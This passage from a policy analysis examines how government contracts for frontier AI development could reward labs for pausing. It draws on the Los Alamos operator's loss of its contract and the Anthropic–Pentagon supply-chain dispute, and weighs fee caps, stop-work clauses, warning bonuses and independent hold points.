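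Acea eventually dropped the system because bidders objected to it. Andreyanov and colleagues warn that it suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar contracts. A government commissioning one or two frontier AI systems would hold too few auctions and would not have 136 reliable things to check.

### How the Los Alamos operator lost its contract

Los Alamos National Security's 2006 contract ran for seven years, and good scores could add up to 13 more. The company first fell short in fiscal 2012, when it earned 68 percent of its at-risk fee. An extension required 80 percent, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico noted. Local officials decided against another year, but Neile Miller, a senior official at NNSA, overruled them. Government Executive's *NNSA Defends Contract Extensions but Congressional Scrutiny Expected* (2013) reports that the agency defended itself by saying a rating had to reflect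 all of a contractor's assignments. The operator of Lawrence Livermore had also fallen short that year, at 78 percent. Miller added $541,527 to its fee, which was enough to reach the threshold, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Earned Award Term After NNSA HQ Intervention* (2014).

NNSA may have had good reasons, but it showed both operators that the threshold was negotiable. Allison Bawden of GAO asked about future bidders, "Will they take the contract structures as seriously?" Congress later required NNSA to report any such waivers, according to POGO's *Nuclear contractors award fee slashed by 90 percent* (2015).

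NNSA then became much stricter. The Los Alamos operator earned no extra year for 2013 or 2014. In December 2014, after the waste-drum accident that also cost it most of its fee, NNSA revoked the year that Miller had granted. To earn another year for 2015, the operator needed at least 51 points out of 100 in each of six categories. Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016) reports that it passed five but scored 49 in operations. In May 2015, an accident at an electrical substation had injured nine workers, one of them critically. Under a "four strikes" rule, the three missed years and the revoked one made the operator ineligible for further extensions.

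Tabirian (2016), in *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*, put the unrealised value of the contract at $17 billion to $19 billion, most of which the operator would have spent on running the laboratory. Tyler Przybylek, the official who had designed the contract, told Physics Today that profit added about 3 percent to the budget. At that rate, the partners lost perhaps $500 million to $570 million in profit over nine years, before discounting, which is still roughly ten times the 2014 fee cut.

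It's hard to find much evidence that the threat of losing the contract changed the operator's conduct. Its operations score rose from zero in 2014 to 49 in 2015, and its other five scores also improved, but the fee cut and the bad publicity could explain this equally well. Officials still cut its 2015 fee by a further $7.7 million under the conditional payment clause, according to NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005, updated until 2018). Livermore had a nearly identical contract and many of the same corporate partners, but avoided such prominent failures. A former Los Alamos official attributed the difference to the laboratories' cultures.

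### Why the threat was weak

The managers who could have changed Los Alamos often did not expect to stay. Robert Kuckuck, a former director, said that none of the industry people he saw arrive had long-term career plans at the laboratory. The former official said that Bechtel rotated its people in and out, and that the permanent staff realised they could wait for Bechtel's people to leave. A manager on a three-year posting gains little when the company earns a contract year that starts six years from now. A customer could partly correct for this by requiring the company to defer some of its managers' bonuses until the company has earned the later years.

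Replacing the operator also took a long time. *Los Alamos contract extended for another year* (Kramer, 2016) reported that NNSA needed more time to choose new contractors for both Los Alamos and Sandia, so it let the old operator run Los Alamos through fiscal 2018. NNSA had earlier revoked this same year as a punishment, and it came with up to $43.9 million in fees. By then the operator could not earn any more years, and 80 percent of its fee was fixed. It improperly shipped plutonium by plane in June 2017, during this final period, although one incident is weak evidence that it had stopped caring.

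The University of California, a partner in the old operator, did not lose the work because it also belonged to the successor, Triad. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and even fewer can train a frontier AI model.

A handover would probably be even harder in an AI project. When Westinghouse took over Savannah River, the workers and their knowledge stayed. Researchers at a frontier lab work for the company and might not move to a rival that replaced it. The rival would also have to take over a model it had not trained. A lab that knows this has less reason to fear replacement. It may still fear that a new government will cancel the project, but careful work does little to prevent that, so the fear only makes the lab value future fees less.

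### When the customer punishes restraint

A customer can use the prospect of future work to reward good performance, but it can also use it to punish a supplier that says no. In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed its agreement with the Pentagon. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, an account sympathetic to Anthropic, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that the agreement explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human involvement in decisions to kill. The agreement's text is confidential, and he acknowledges that some of Anthropic's other safeguards may have depended on the working relationship and Anthropic's ability to withdraw, not on enforceable terms.

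The Pentagon later asked to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. The two sides couldn't agree, and in early 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contract. OpenAI began negotiating a replacement deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday.

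The Pentagon held that a private company should not set policy for the military. This is a serious argument because elected governments answer to voters for how their forces act, and a commander who depends on an AI model has reason to worry if the supplier can restrict it over a disagreement. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority.

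On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation under a different law was unlawful.

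On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

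The dispute concerned how the military could use finished models, not whether a lab could pause development, so it is indirect evidence about pauses. But it makes a customer's promise to tolerate restraint harder to believe. By thezvi's account, the same defence secretary accepted the original limits and later demanded the change, so a lab can't assume that a promise will hold even until the next election. The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors generally.

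More hopefully, OpenAI announced amendments to its own deal within days, including a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Lawyers disagreed about how much the new wording would prevent, but the Pentagon was evidently willing to discuss some limits with a supplier it trusted. A lab's willingness to refuse may also depend on how it is organised. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), by two law professors in Bloomberg Government, argues that OpenAI's structure makes it easier to justify defence work as a source of income for its charitable parent, while Anthropic's leaves less room for that. It adds that a company that declines such work risks losing revenue and strategic position to competitors.

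### Promises a lab could believe

To reward caution over time, a joint project would have to promise that a lab would not lose future work because of a justified pause. The contract could leave the months of a pause out of the annual score and add them to the end of the term, so that the lab would not lose an award year by stopping. Someone other than the official waiting for the model, such as a panel of experts appointed jointly by the participating governments, would have to decide whether the pause was justified.

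The project would also have to limit what its members could do outside the contract. A promise not to cancel gives a lab little protection if one government can respond to a pause by barring the lab from other public work. The members could agree not to ban a lab from public contracts for a pause that the panel had approved. An ordinary contract might not override a national-security law, so this protection would need legislation in some countries.

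Governments cannot easily bind their successors, and even Brookhaven's earned years depend on available funds. Money set aside at the start is more credible. Suppose the lab thinks pausing carries a 30 percent chance of losing future work worth $540 million, an expected loss of $162 million. If the project had placed $200 million with an independent third party, to be paid to the lab if the project dropped it after a justified pause, the expected loss would fall to $102 million. Eliminating the expected loss would require setting aside the full $540 million, which is one reason to combine a smaller payment with legal protection.

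These protections could also shelter a careless lab. The project should therefore cancel them if the lab hides a test result or keeps training without a required approval. It should also publish its reasons whenever it waives a penalty, so that the lab doesn't learn to expect waivers, as the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore could after 2012. The project would also need another lab ready to take over. Owning the computers and the model would help, as would paying a second lab to work on part of the system from the beginning. The second lab would have to be free to pause on the same terms. Otherwise, the first lab would be competing for future work against a rival with more reason to hurry.

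## Could a fee replace a frontier lab's lost commercial returns?

A government might ask a frontier lab working on a public project to keep its best models off the market or to move its best researchers to government work. The lab could then lose revenue from the models it withheld, fall behind rivals that kept selling, and lose the growth that investors had already paid for in its share price. These losses overlap because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. A government that paid for both the fall in the share price and the missing sales would pay for some of the same profits twice.

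The accounts in Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, give a rough idea of the sums involved. The company published the S-1 in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

### Withheld models, rivals and growth

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Suppose the project wanted to withhold a model that would have brought in $1 billion a month for six months. At the same ratio of computing spending to revenue, about $2.9 billion of that $6 billion would have gone to computing. Anthropic may still owe that money if it withholds the model, because it has signed $630 billion in computing contracts and cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. If the lab had to pay for the computers while they stood idle, it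 would lose the full $6 billion. If the project rented them at cost, the lab would lose about $3.1 billion.

A lab can evidently withhold a leading model for a while and still grow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted in June 2026 that Anthropic had not widely released its Mythos model, which it was using with partners to find and fix security flaws. That month the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models (The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026)). It restored access on 1 July (Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026)). Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have risen further without these restrictions.

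It is harder to compensate a lab for falling behind its rivals, because money may not restore its lead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that a weak quarter and blames it partly on models that compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. As he reads the S-1, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that missed a year of that work could end up with products far behind its rivals'.

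The same fear makes labs reluctant to stop alone. Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. If a government could make every leading lab pause on the same terms, none would fall behind the others, and the government would have much less to compensate. That would take a law or an international agreement, since a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

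Growth in the share price is by far the largest item. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were mostly paying for profits the company had not yet made.

### How large a fee US law allows

US law limits the fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to 15 percent of the estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, and to 10 percent for most other work. Both figures appear in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.404-4 Profit*. The 15 percent cap for defence contracts comes from the U.S. Code's *§ 3322. Cost contracts*, so a contracting officer cannot waive it.

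The fee caps do not cover award-fee, incentive-fee or fixed-price contracts, or agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI labs. Even an AI project under the ordinary rules might stop being subject to the caps as it progresses, because FAR's *Subpart 16.3* advises against cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for developing major systems once early work has shown that the project is likely to succeed and the government has set reasonably firm goals.

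A more practical obstacle is how officials calculate a reasonable fee. The regulation lists six factors for them to consider, including the difficulty of the work, the contractor's cost risk and its past record. Profits that the contractor gives up elsewhere are not among them. Agencies may add their own factors, so an official could include lost sales, but the listed factors would normally favor a low fee, because a lab that received all its costs and a fixed fee for a set level of effort would bear the least cost risk of any contractor.

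The fee would fall further because officials must calculate it on costs that exclude equipment the contractor buys and charges directly to the contract. If a $10 billion project included $4 billion of chips bought for it, a 15 percent rate would produce a fee of $900 million, not $1.5 billion. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing but, as Tully reports, it is starting to buy chips for some data centres. A percentage fee would give a lab a reason to keep renting.

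### The arithmetic for Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic gave up its whole commercial business for the project and its shareholders wanted a return of 10 percent a year. On the company's value of $1.75 trillion, the fee would have to be $175 billion a year. To earn that much, the company would need about $1.17 trillion of reimbursed work a year at the 15 percent limit, or $1.75 trillion at the 10 percent limit. Even the smaller amount is more than 30 times what the Department of Energy spent through all its management and operating contracts in fiscal 2023.

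Anthropic's valuation depends on the date and on how many shares are counted. At the same closing price of about $97, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees and other investors are entitled to but do not yet hold. By 3 December the price had reached $118.86, and *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a bulletin from a Chinese business newspaper, put the company's value at $1.57 trillion. With the larger count it would be about $2.14 trillion.

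| Date and share count | Company's value | 10 percent return, per year | Reimbursed work needed each year at a 15 percent fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, smaller count | $1.3 trillion | $130 billion | $867 billion |
| 19 November, larger count | $1.75 trillion | $175 billion | $1.17 trillion |
| 3 December, smaller count | $1.57 trillion | $157 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| 3 December, larger count | $2.14 trillion | $214 billion | $1.43 trillion |

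An ordinary fee could more than replace Anthropic's current adjusted profit. In the third quarter its adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares, was 11 percent. At that quarter's pace, the company would spend about $60 billion a year and earn about $7.4 billion. If a government reimbursed all of that spending and added a legally allowed fee of 15 percent, the fee would be about $9 billion. A fee of $175 billion on the same spending would be nearly three times the cost.

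Even a huge expansion of the work would not close the gap. If the project took over all $630 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts and paid for them over five years, a 15 percent fee would come to about $19 billion a year. (Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, which would raise the fee to $24 billion.)

DuPont and AT&T had no lost commercial returns to replace when they agreed to work for almost nothing. Time reported in 1950 that DuPont's president had written to the company's 122,000 stockholders about its second one-dollar contract. Those stockholders still owned a large chemical business, which went on selling its products while the government paid the salaries of the DuPont staff it borrowed. AT&T still had its telephone network, and the government work was a side business for both companies.

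A frontier lab's public work would need the same models, computers and researchers as its commercial work. Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A nominal or modest fee might still be enough for such a company, but probably only if the project left most of its commercial work unaffected.

### Paying for less than the whole company

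The customer could therefore let the lab keep selling its existing models, and any new ones that passed the project's safety evaluations, and pay it only for the sales it lost. This is much cheaper, but the lab would still have a commercial incentive to work fast, so it would matter more to keep the project's staff separate and limit reuse of its results.

The customer could also pay only for a delay. If a pause postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six months and changed nothing else, investors who wanted a 10 percent return would value the company about 4.7 percent lower. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is a one-time loss of about $81 billion. If the pause affected one model that accounted for a tenth of the company's value, the loss would be about $8 billion, which a government could plausibly pay. These estimates assume that rivals also pause. If they didn't, the lab could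 lose customers permanently, and neither side could reliably estimate that loss in advance.

### Buying shares instead of paying a fee

A government could instead buy the company. Borrowing its market price of $1.75 trillion at an assumed interest rate of 4 percent would cost $70 billion a year, less than half the $175 billion fee, and the government would own any profits the company made. Part of this saving is misleading, because shareholders want a 10 percent return to compensate for the risk that the company might fail, and a buyout would pass that risk to taxpayers. The sellers would probably also demand more than the market price.

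A buyout would end the shareholders' interest in rapid sales, which no fee can do. But it would mean absorbing the lab, which governments hire contractors to avoid, and it would need the founders' consent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A government that bought every ordinary share still could not outvote the founders on those matters. A separate trust can elect most of the directors.

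A minority stake would be cheaper, at $175 billion for a tenth of the company. It would give taxpayers a share of the gains and might make a large fee easier to defend. However, buying shares from existing investors compensates only those who sell and leaves the lab with as much reason to hurry as before. The government would also profit from an early release, which might make its officials less willing to order a pause.

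Governments might be able to pay less if they can force labs to accept contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US government compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence, although experts dispute whether the government could use it to take over frontier AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists possible nationalisation among its political risks. A lab that expected to be compelled might accept a smaller fee. But a government that forced a lab into the project could lose the goodwill of the researchers it was relying on to be careful.

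### Purchase guarantees and prizes

The US government has used purchase guarantees to obtain medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies had little reason to develop these products because almost nobody else would buy them. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 created a fund of $5.6 billion over ten years that let the government promise to buy products still in development.

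The programme's first large contract failed. In 2004 the government agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Most of the money was due on delivery, which left VaxGen to cover the costs of development for too long. The company had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created an agency, BARDA, to pay companies for stages of development before delivery.

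A purchase guarantee could help with AI models that are too dangerous for general sale but useful to a few trusted customers. Anthropic's work with selected partners to find security flaws using Mythos suggests that such a market exists. A government could promise to buy $3 billion of restricted access to a withheld model, which is about what the lab lost in the earlier example when the project rented its computers. The promise should depend on the model passing a safety evaluation, which the customer would pay for separately.

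Unlike an anthrax vaccine, frontier AI has plenty of other buyers. A guarantee creates a market for the vaccine, but an AI lab would be giving up sales in a very profitable market that already exists. A guarantee for an AI model would therefore have to be much larger, or apply only to models that the lab could not sell widely anyway.

Prizes would do less for investors, since a lab might spend heavily and win nothing. If a lab had a one in four chance of winning a $20 billion prize, the prize would be worth $5 billion to it on average, before costs. A prize for the first lab to build a powerful system would also encourage the race that the project was meant to slow. A prize for a safeguard that every lab could use would avoid this problem, and the losing labs would still benefit from the winner's work.

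### Should the public pay at all?

Critics could object that a government would be paying for profits that may never exist. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and $1.75 trillion at the close. A fee based on a 10 percent return would have differed by $26 billion a year depending on which value was used. If investors came to expect generous compensation, they would also bid up the share price, and the government would have to pay for the increase.

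Averaging the share price over several months before the project's announcement would solve some of this. A better solution is to leave the share price out of the contract and pay for costs and lost sales that an auditor can check. The customer could also recover part of a delay payment if the model later sold well.

Shareholders may also have a weak claim to full compensation. Anthropic told them in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to more than its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit sales of the most capable models. People who bought shares after such warnings accepted some risk that Anthropic would hold back commercially,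 and the directors could probably justify taking a public contract that paid less than commercial work.

The more troubling objection is that compensation would reward companies for creating a danger, since a lab could build a model that was unsafe to sell and then collect money for not selling it. The lab's expected profits also leave out any harm too large for it to pay for. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

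Supporters of compensation could answer that a lab has a strong reason not to admit a danger if doing so would lose it billions, and that voluntary projects have to offer companies something. The customer can limit the perverse incentive by compensating a lab only for models that the project commissioned or approved before training began, and by paying nothing if the lab broke safety rules or concealed a result. Governments could also ban the sale of any model that exceeds a dangerous capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The lab would then have no lawful sales of such a model to lose, and its rivals would face the same ban.

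## Which contract would reward a lab for pausing?

Suppose a lab is halfway through a public project when its tests suggest that the model is close to a dangerous capability threshold. Its staff want to stop training for three months to investigate. Idle staff and computers would cost $200 million a month, or $600 million in all. The lab's contract determines how much of that it would pay.

### One pause under five contracts

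Suppose the project is expected to take two years and cost $6 billion. Without a pause, the lab would make $360 million under every contract except the nominal-fee one.

| Contract | Lab's profit after a three-month pause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $360 million | None |
| Nominal fee | $1 | None |
| Award fee | $320 million to $370 million | Between a $40 million loss and a $10 million gain |
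| Incentive fee, 70/30 | $150 million | $210 million loss |
| Fixed-price milestones | Loss of $260 million | $620 million loss |

The first two rows assume that the customer accepts the idle time as an allowable cost and approves the extra spending. Even then, a fixed fee is worth slightly less, because the lab earns the same $360 million over 27 months instead of 24.

Under the award fee, the lab can earn up to $100 million in each six-month period, and officials usually pay 90 percent. If the lab pauses, it receives $40 million less than usual if officials treat the pause as a delay and pay 50 percent, but only $10 million more if they approve of its caution and pay the full amount.

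If a three-month pause adds $600 million in costs, a lab on an incentive-fee contract loses 30 percent of that amount, or $180 million, from its fee. The contract also deducts $10 million for each month of delay, or $30 million in total. A lab on fixed-price milestones pays the whole $600 million itself and waits three more months for its next payment. If that payment is $1 billion and the lab borrows at 8 percent a year, the wait costs it another $20 million.

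A fixed or nominal fee removes the penalty for pausing but doesn't reward it. The lab's choice then depends on how cautious its managers are and on what it would lose elsewhere from the delay, including commercial revenue.

### Halts that the customer orders

The customer can cancel the loss under the incentive fee by adding $600 million to the target cost and moving the delivery date back by three months. In millions of dollars, the formula then gives

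360 + 0.3 × (6,600 − 6,600) = 360

and the lab owes no deduction for lateness. The customer should wait and add what the pause actually cost. If it raised the target by $600 million in advance and the lab spent only $450 million, the lab would make an extra $45 million.

A standard US contract clause already provides for this kind of reset. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Stop-Work Order* (1989), an official can order a contractor to stop for up to 90 days. If the halt makes the work slower or more expensive, the official must make an "equitable adjustment", a fair change to the contract's terms. On a fixed-price contract, that means a higher price, later dates or both. The version for cost-reimbursement contracts, which appears in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order*, also covers the estimated cost, the fee and any other affected terms. If the customer ordered a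 three-month halt and made a fair adjustment, a lab on any of the five contracts could lose little.

The stop-work clause would suit an AI project in some ways. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* allows it in research and development contracts and gives "advancement in the state-of-the-art" as one reason to use it. But officials don't have to include it. They also need approval from above the contracting officer to issue a stop-work order, and should issue one only when the two sides can't feasibly agree on a suspension.

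The 90-day limit could be a serious problem if a lab needed longer to make its model safe. Unless the lab agrees to extend the halt, the official must then let the work resume or terminate it. A lab that asked for a stop-work order would therefore risk termination. If the government terminated the work for its own convenience, it would pay the reasonable costs of the halt, but the lab might lose the fee it expected from the rest of the project.

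The clause also doesn't cover a halt that the lab starts itself. If officials took a week to respond to a warning, the lab would run up about $47 million in idle costs before the order protected it. A contract for AI development could fix this by treating the lab's own halt as an ordered one from the moment the lab notified the customer, perhaps for the first two weeks. By then the customer should have decided whether to extend the halt.

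Different rules apply when work is stopped because of danger. The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000) contains a clause for the contractors that run the department's laboratories. If a contractor's conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger, an official can stop the work, and the contractor gets no extra time or fee. Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract includes both ordinary stops and stops for danger. The laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* lets only the contracting officer order an ordinary stop, but any Department of Energy employee can order one for danger. Under a federal construction clause in the Forest Service's *Contract Clauses*, a contractor also gets no adjustment when officials stop work because it has failed to correct a safety problem.

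These rules make sense when the contractor has been careless, since it shouldn't earn more by creating a hazard. But they could go badly wrong in AI development. A lab might follow every instruction, discover that its model had become dangerous, report it, and then be told that its own work had caused the danger. Under the incentive fee, how the halt was classified would make a $210 million difference to the lab. The contract should therefore treat a halt as an ordinary one if the lab reported the danger promptly and had followed the agreed safety rules. The harsher terms should apply only if the lab broke those rules or hid something.

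The wording of all these clauses may change soon. In *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026), the Department of War told its contracting officers that from 16 March they should use a rewritten version of the part that governs stop-work orders. An AI project would do better to write its own pause terms than to rely on the standard ones.

### Paying for tests

A lab pauses only after someone notices a danger, so the customer also has to pay for looking for dangers. The customer can reimburse each evaluation separately, whatever the result. The lab then loses nothing by running the test, but it may still lose money because of what the test reveals. If a bad result would lead to a pause that costs the lab $210 million, reimbursement gives it little incentive to test.

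The contract would also have to specify how often the lab tests. Company safety frameworks, which set out how labs will handle dangerous models, differed widely on this in 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubled. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold during a project, these rules would require six, three and two rounds of evaluation, respectively. At $20 million a round, the strictest schedule would cost $80 million more than the loosest, about as much as 12 days of idle staff and computing.

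More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of six evaluations had a 5 percent chance of wrongly indicating danger, a project would have 0.3 false alarms on average. If each false alarm led to a three-month pause, the average cost per project would be $180 million. If the lab instead stopped for two weeks to repeat the test, and paused fully only after a second bad result, the average would fall to about $36 million.

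That calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests share a flaw, the second will probably repeat the first's mistake, so a different team should design it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for staged pauses would fit this approach.

A lab paid per test has some reason to run many easy ones. The customer can limit this by agreeing on the tests in advance and having an independent evaluator choose some of them.

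### Paying a lab to wait

A standby payment covers the lab's costs during a pause and may add a fee. In the example, the lab's fixed fee comes to $15 million per month of planned work, so a standby fee of $15 million a month would leave it no worse off pausing than working. If the standby fee were higher, the lab could earn more by pausing, and if there were none, its staff would be committed to the project without earning the lab a fee.

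Even a well-chosen standby rate gives the lab little reason to resume work quickly, and the lab may want a longer pause than the problem requires. The customer could pay the standby fee for the first three months and only reimburse costs after that. It should keep reimbursing costs, because a lab facing a bill of $200 million a month would be under pressure to declare the problem solved. A safety panel, not the lab, should decide when the pause ends.

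Idle computers are the largest expense of a pause, but a lab can often use them for something else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI by moving computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In its illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing devoted to capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent.

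The same idea could halve the cost of the pause. Suppose that computing makes up $150 million of the $200 million a month. If the lab used a third of the computers to work on the safety problem, and paid for the rest at cost to serve customers with its existing models, the project would pay only $100 million a month, all of it for useful work.

But a lab could abuse this arrangement by using the freed computers to train its own next model, so that it was paid for a pause while continuing the dangerous kind of work. The stop-work clause might encourage this, because it requires the contractor to keep the cost of the halt down, and reassigning people and machines is an obvious way to do so. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. A customer could make standby payments conditional on such an audit.

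Security staff should keep working during a pause, because the lab still has a nearly dangerous model on its computers, and anyone who stole it would keep developing it.

### Paying for a warning

A contract that covers every cost of a pause makes the lab financially indifferent to pausing. The customer could also pay a bonus when the lab reports a dangerous capability and an independent evaluator confirms it. Unlike a reduced penalty for self-reporting, a bonus gives the lab a reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

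Suppose the lab loses U by pausing, after all reimbursements, and sees a probability q that the evaluator will confirm its warning. If it expects to lose nothing by staying silent, it needs a bonus larger than U/q to pause and give the warning.

| Chance that the evaluator confirms the warning | Bonus needed if the pause costs the lab $210 million | Bonus needed if it costs the lab $10 million |
|---|---|---|
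| 80% | $262.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 50% | $420 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $2.1 billion | $100 million |

The bonus is affordable only if the contract already protects the lab from most of the cost of pausing. Even then, the lab will usually earn no bonus for weak early signs of danger, which are often the most useful warnings. Paying for unconfirmed warnings would solve that problem but encourage labs to raise many worthless ones. A better compromise would be to reimburse every halt the lab calls in good faith and pay the bonus only for confirmed dangers.

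A large bonus could also tempt a lab to create the danger it reports. A lab that spent $15 million pushing a model over the threshold and collected $20 million for reporting it would make $5 million. The customer should pay no more than once for each type of danger, and nothing for an ability that the lab deliberately trained into the model without permission.

A lab that loses money by pausing wants high thresholds, which its models will rarely reach, while a lab that expects a bonus wants low ones. In either case, someone other than the lab should set the thresholds before training starts. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for a pause. The customer could pay the bonus at the lower threshold, when the lab has less to lose by reporting a capability and more time to prepare safeguards.

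Existing company thresholds would need revision before a contract could use them. Hastings-Woodhouse found that many were vague and that the frameworks generally didn't specify how to test whether a model had crossed them. It can also be unclear what should happen when a model crosses one. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, a California legislator, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A company may reasonably launch such a model if its safeguards are strong enough, but a contract should say which thresholds require a halt and which only require more protection.

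### Holding back part of the fee

The customer could instead withhold part of the fee until a safety review some years after delivery. NASA and the Department of Energy have both withheld fees until the end of a job, but dangerous behaviour in an AI model may not appear until people have used it for some time.

Suppose the customer withholds 30 percent of the $360 million fee, or $108 million, for two years. If the review has a 30 percent chance of discovering that the lab skipped a pause it should have taken, the lab expects to lose about $32 million by skipping one. That is enough to deter the lab from skipping a pause that would cost it $10 million, but not one that would cost $210 million, so the customer has to fix the basic contract first, as with the warning bonus.

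A withheld fee does not pay the lab to sit idle and gives it no reason to raise false alarms. Its main weakness is that reviewers may judge the lab with hindsight, as they may when cutting fees after an accident. They should judge the lab by its records from the time, which the customer would need to copy and store during the project.

Labs would also charge for the delay in payment. If investors want a 10 percent annual return, $108 million in two years is worth about $89 million today. An independent account that earned interest for the lab would cover part of the difference and reassure the lab that the customer could not spend the money on something else.

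### Hold points

All the arrangements so far leave the lab to decide whether to raise a concern. A hold point is instead a stage at which the lab must stop until an independent evaluator lets it continue. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests hold points before and after the main training run, before the lab uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority.

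Because these stops come at fixed stages, the lab can't avoid them by setting a convenient threshold or reporting a low test score. But if the lab earns its milestone payment only when the evaluator approves the model, it will press for approval. So the customer should pay for the completed work when the lab reaches the hold point, and pay standby if the evaluation takes longer than planned.

The evaluator also needs the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require a test by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, before each release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed evaluator would therefore not delay a release. A contract should require the lab to wait if the evaluator has not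 responded.

That rule would make delays expensive for the customer, which is partly an advantage. With idle costs of about $6.7 million a day, hiring 20 more evaluators at $1 million a year each would cover its cost by saving three days. But officials who saw the standby bill growing might also pressure the evaluator to approve the model. They would have less reason to do so if the project had set aside money for pauses at the outset. Six months of standby would cost $1.2 billion, a fifth of the original budget, and the project could commit any unspent money to safety research.

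Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so evaluators would have to rely on loose judgement while under strong pressure to approve. They might favour some companies over others, stop a project only after it has produced a model worth stealing, or hold it up for too long. Westover adds that developers might avoid tests that could give evaluators a reason to stop them.

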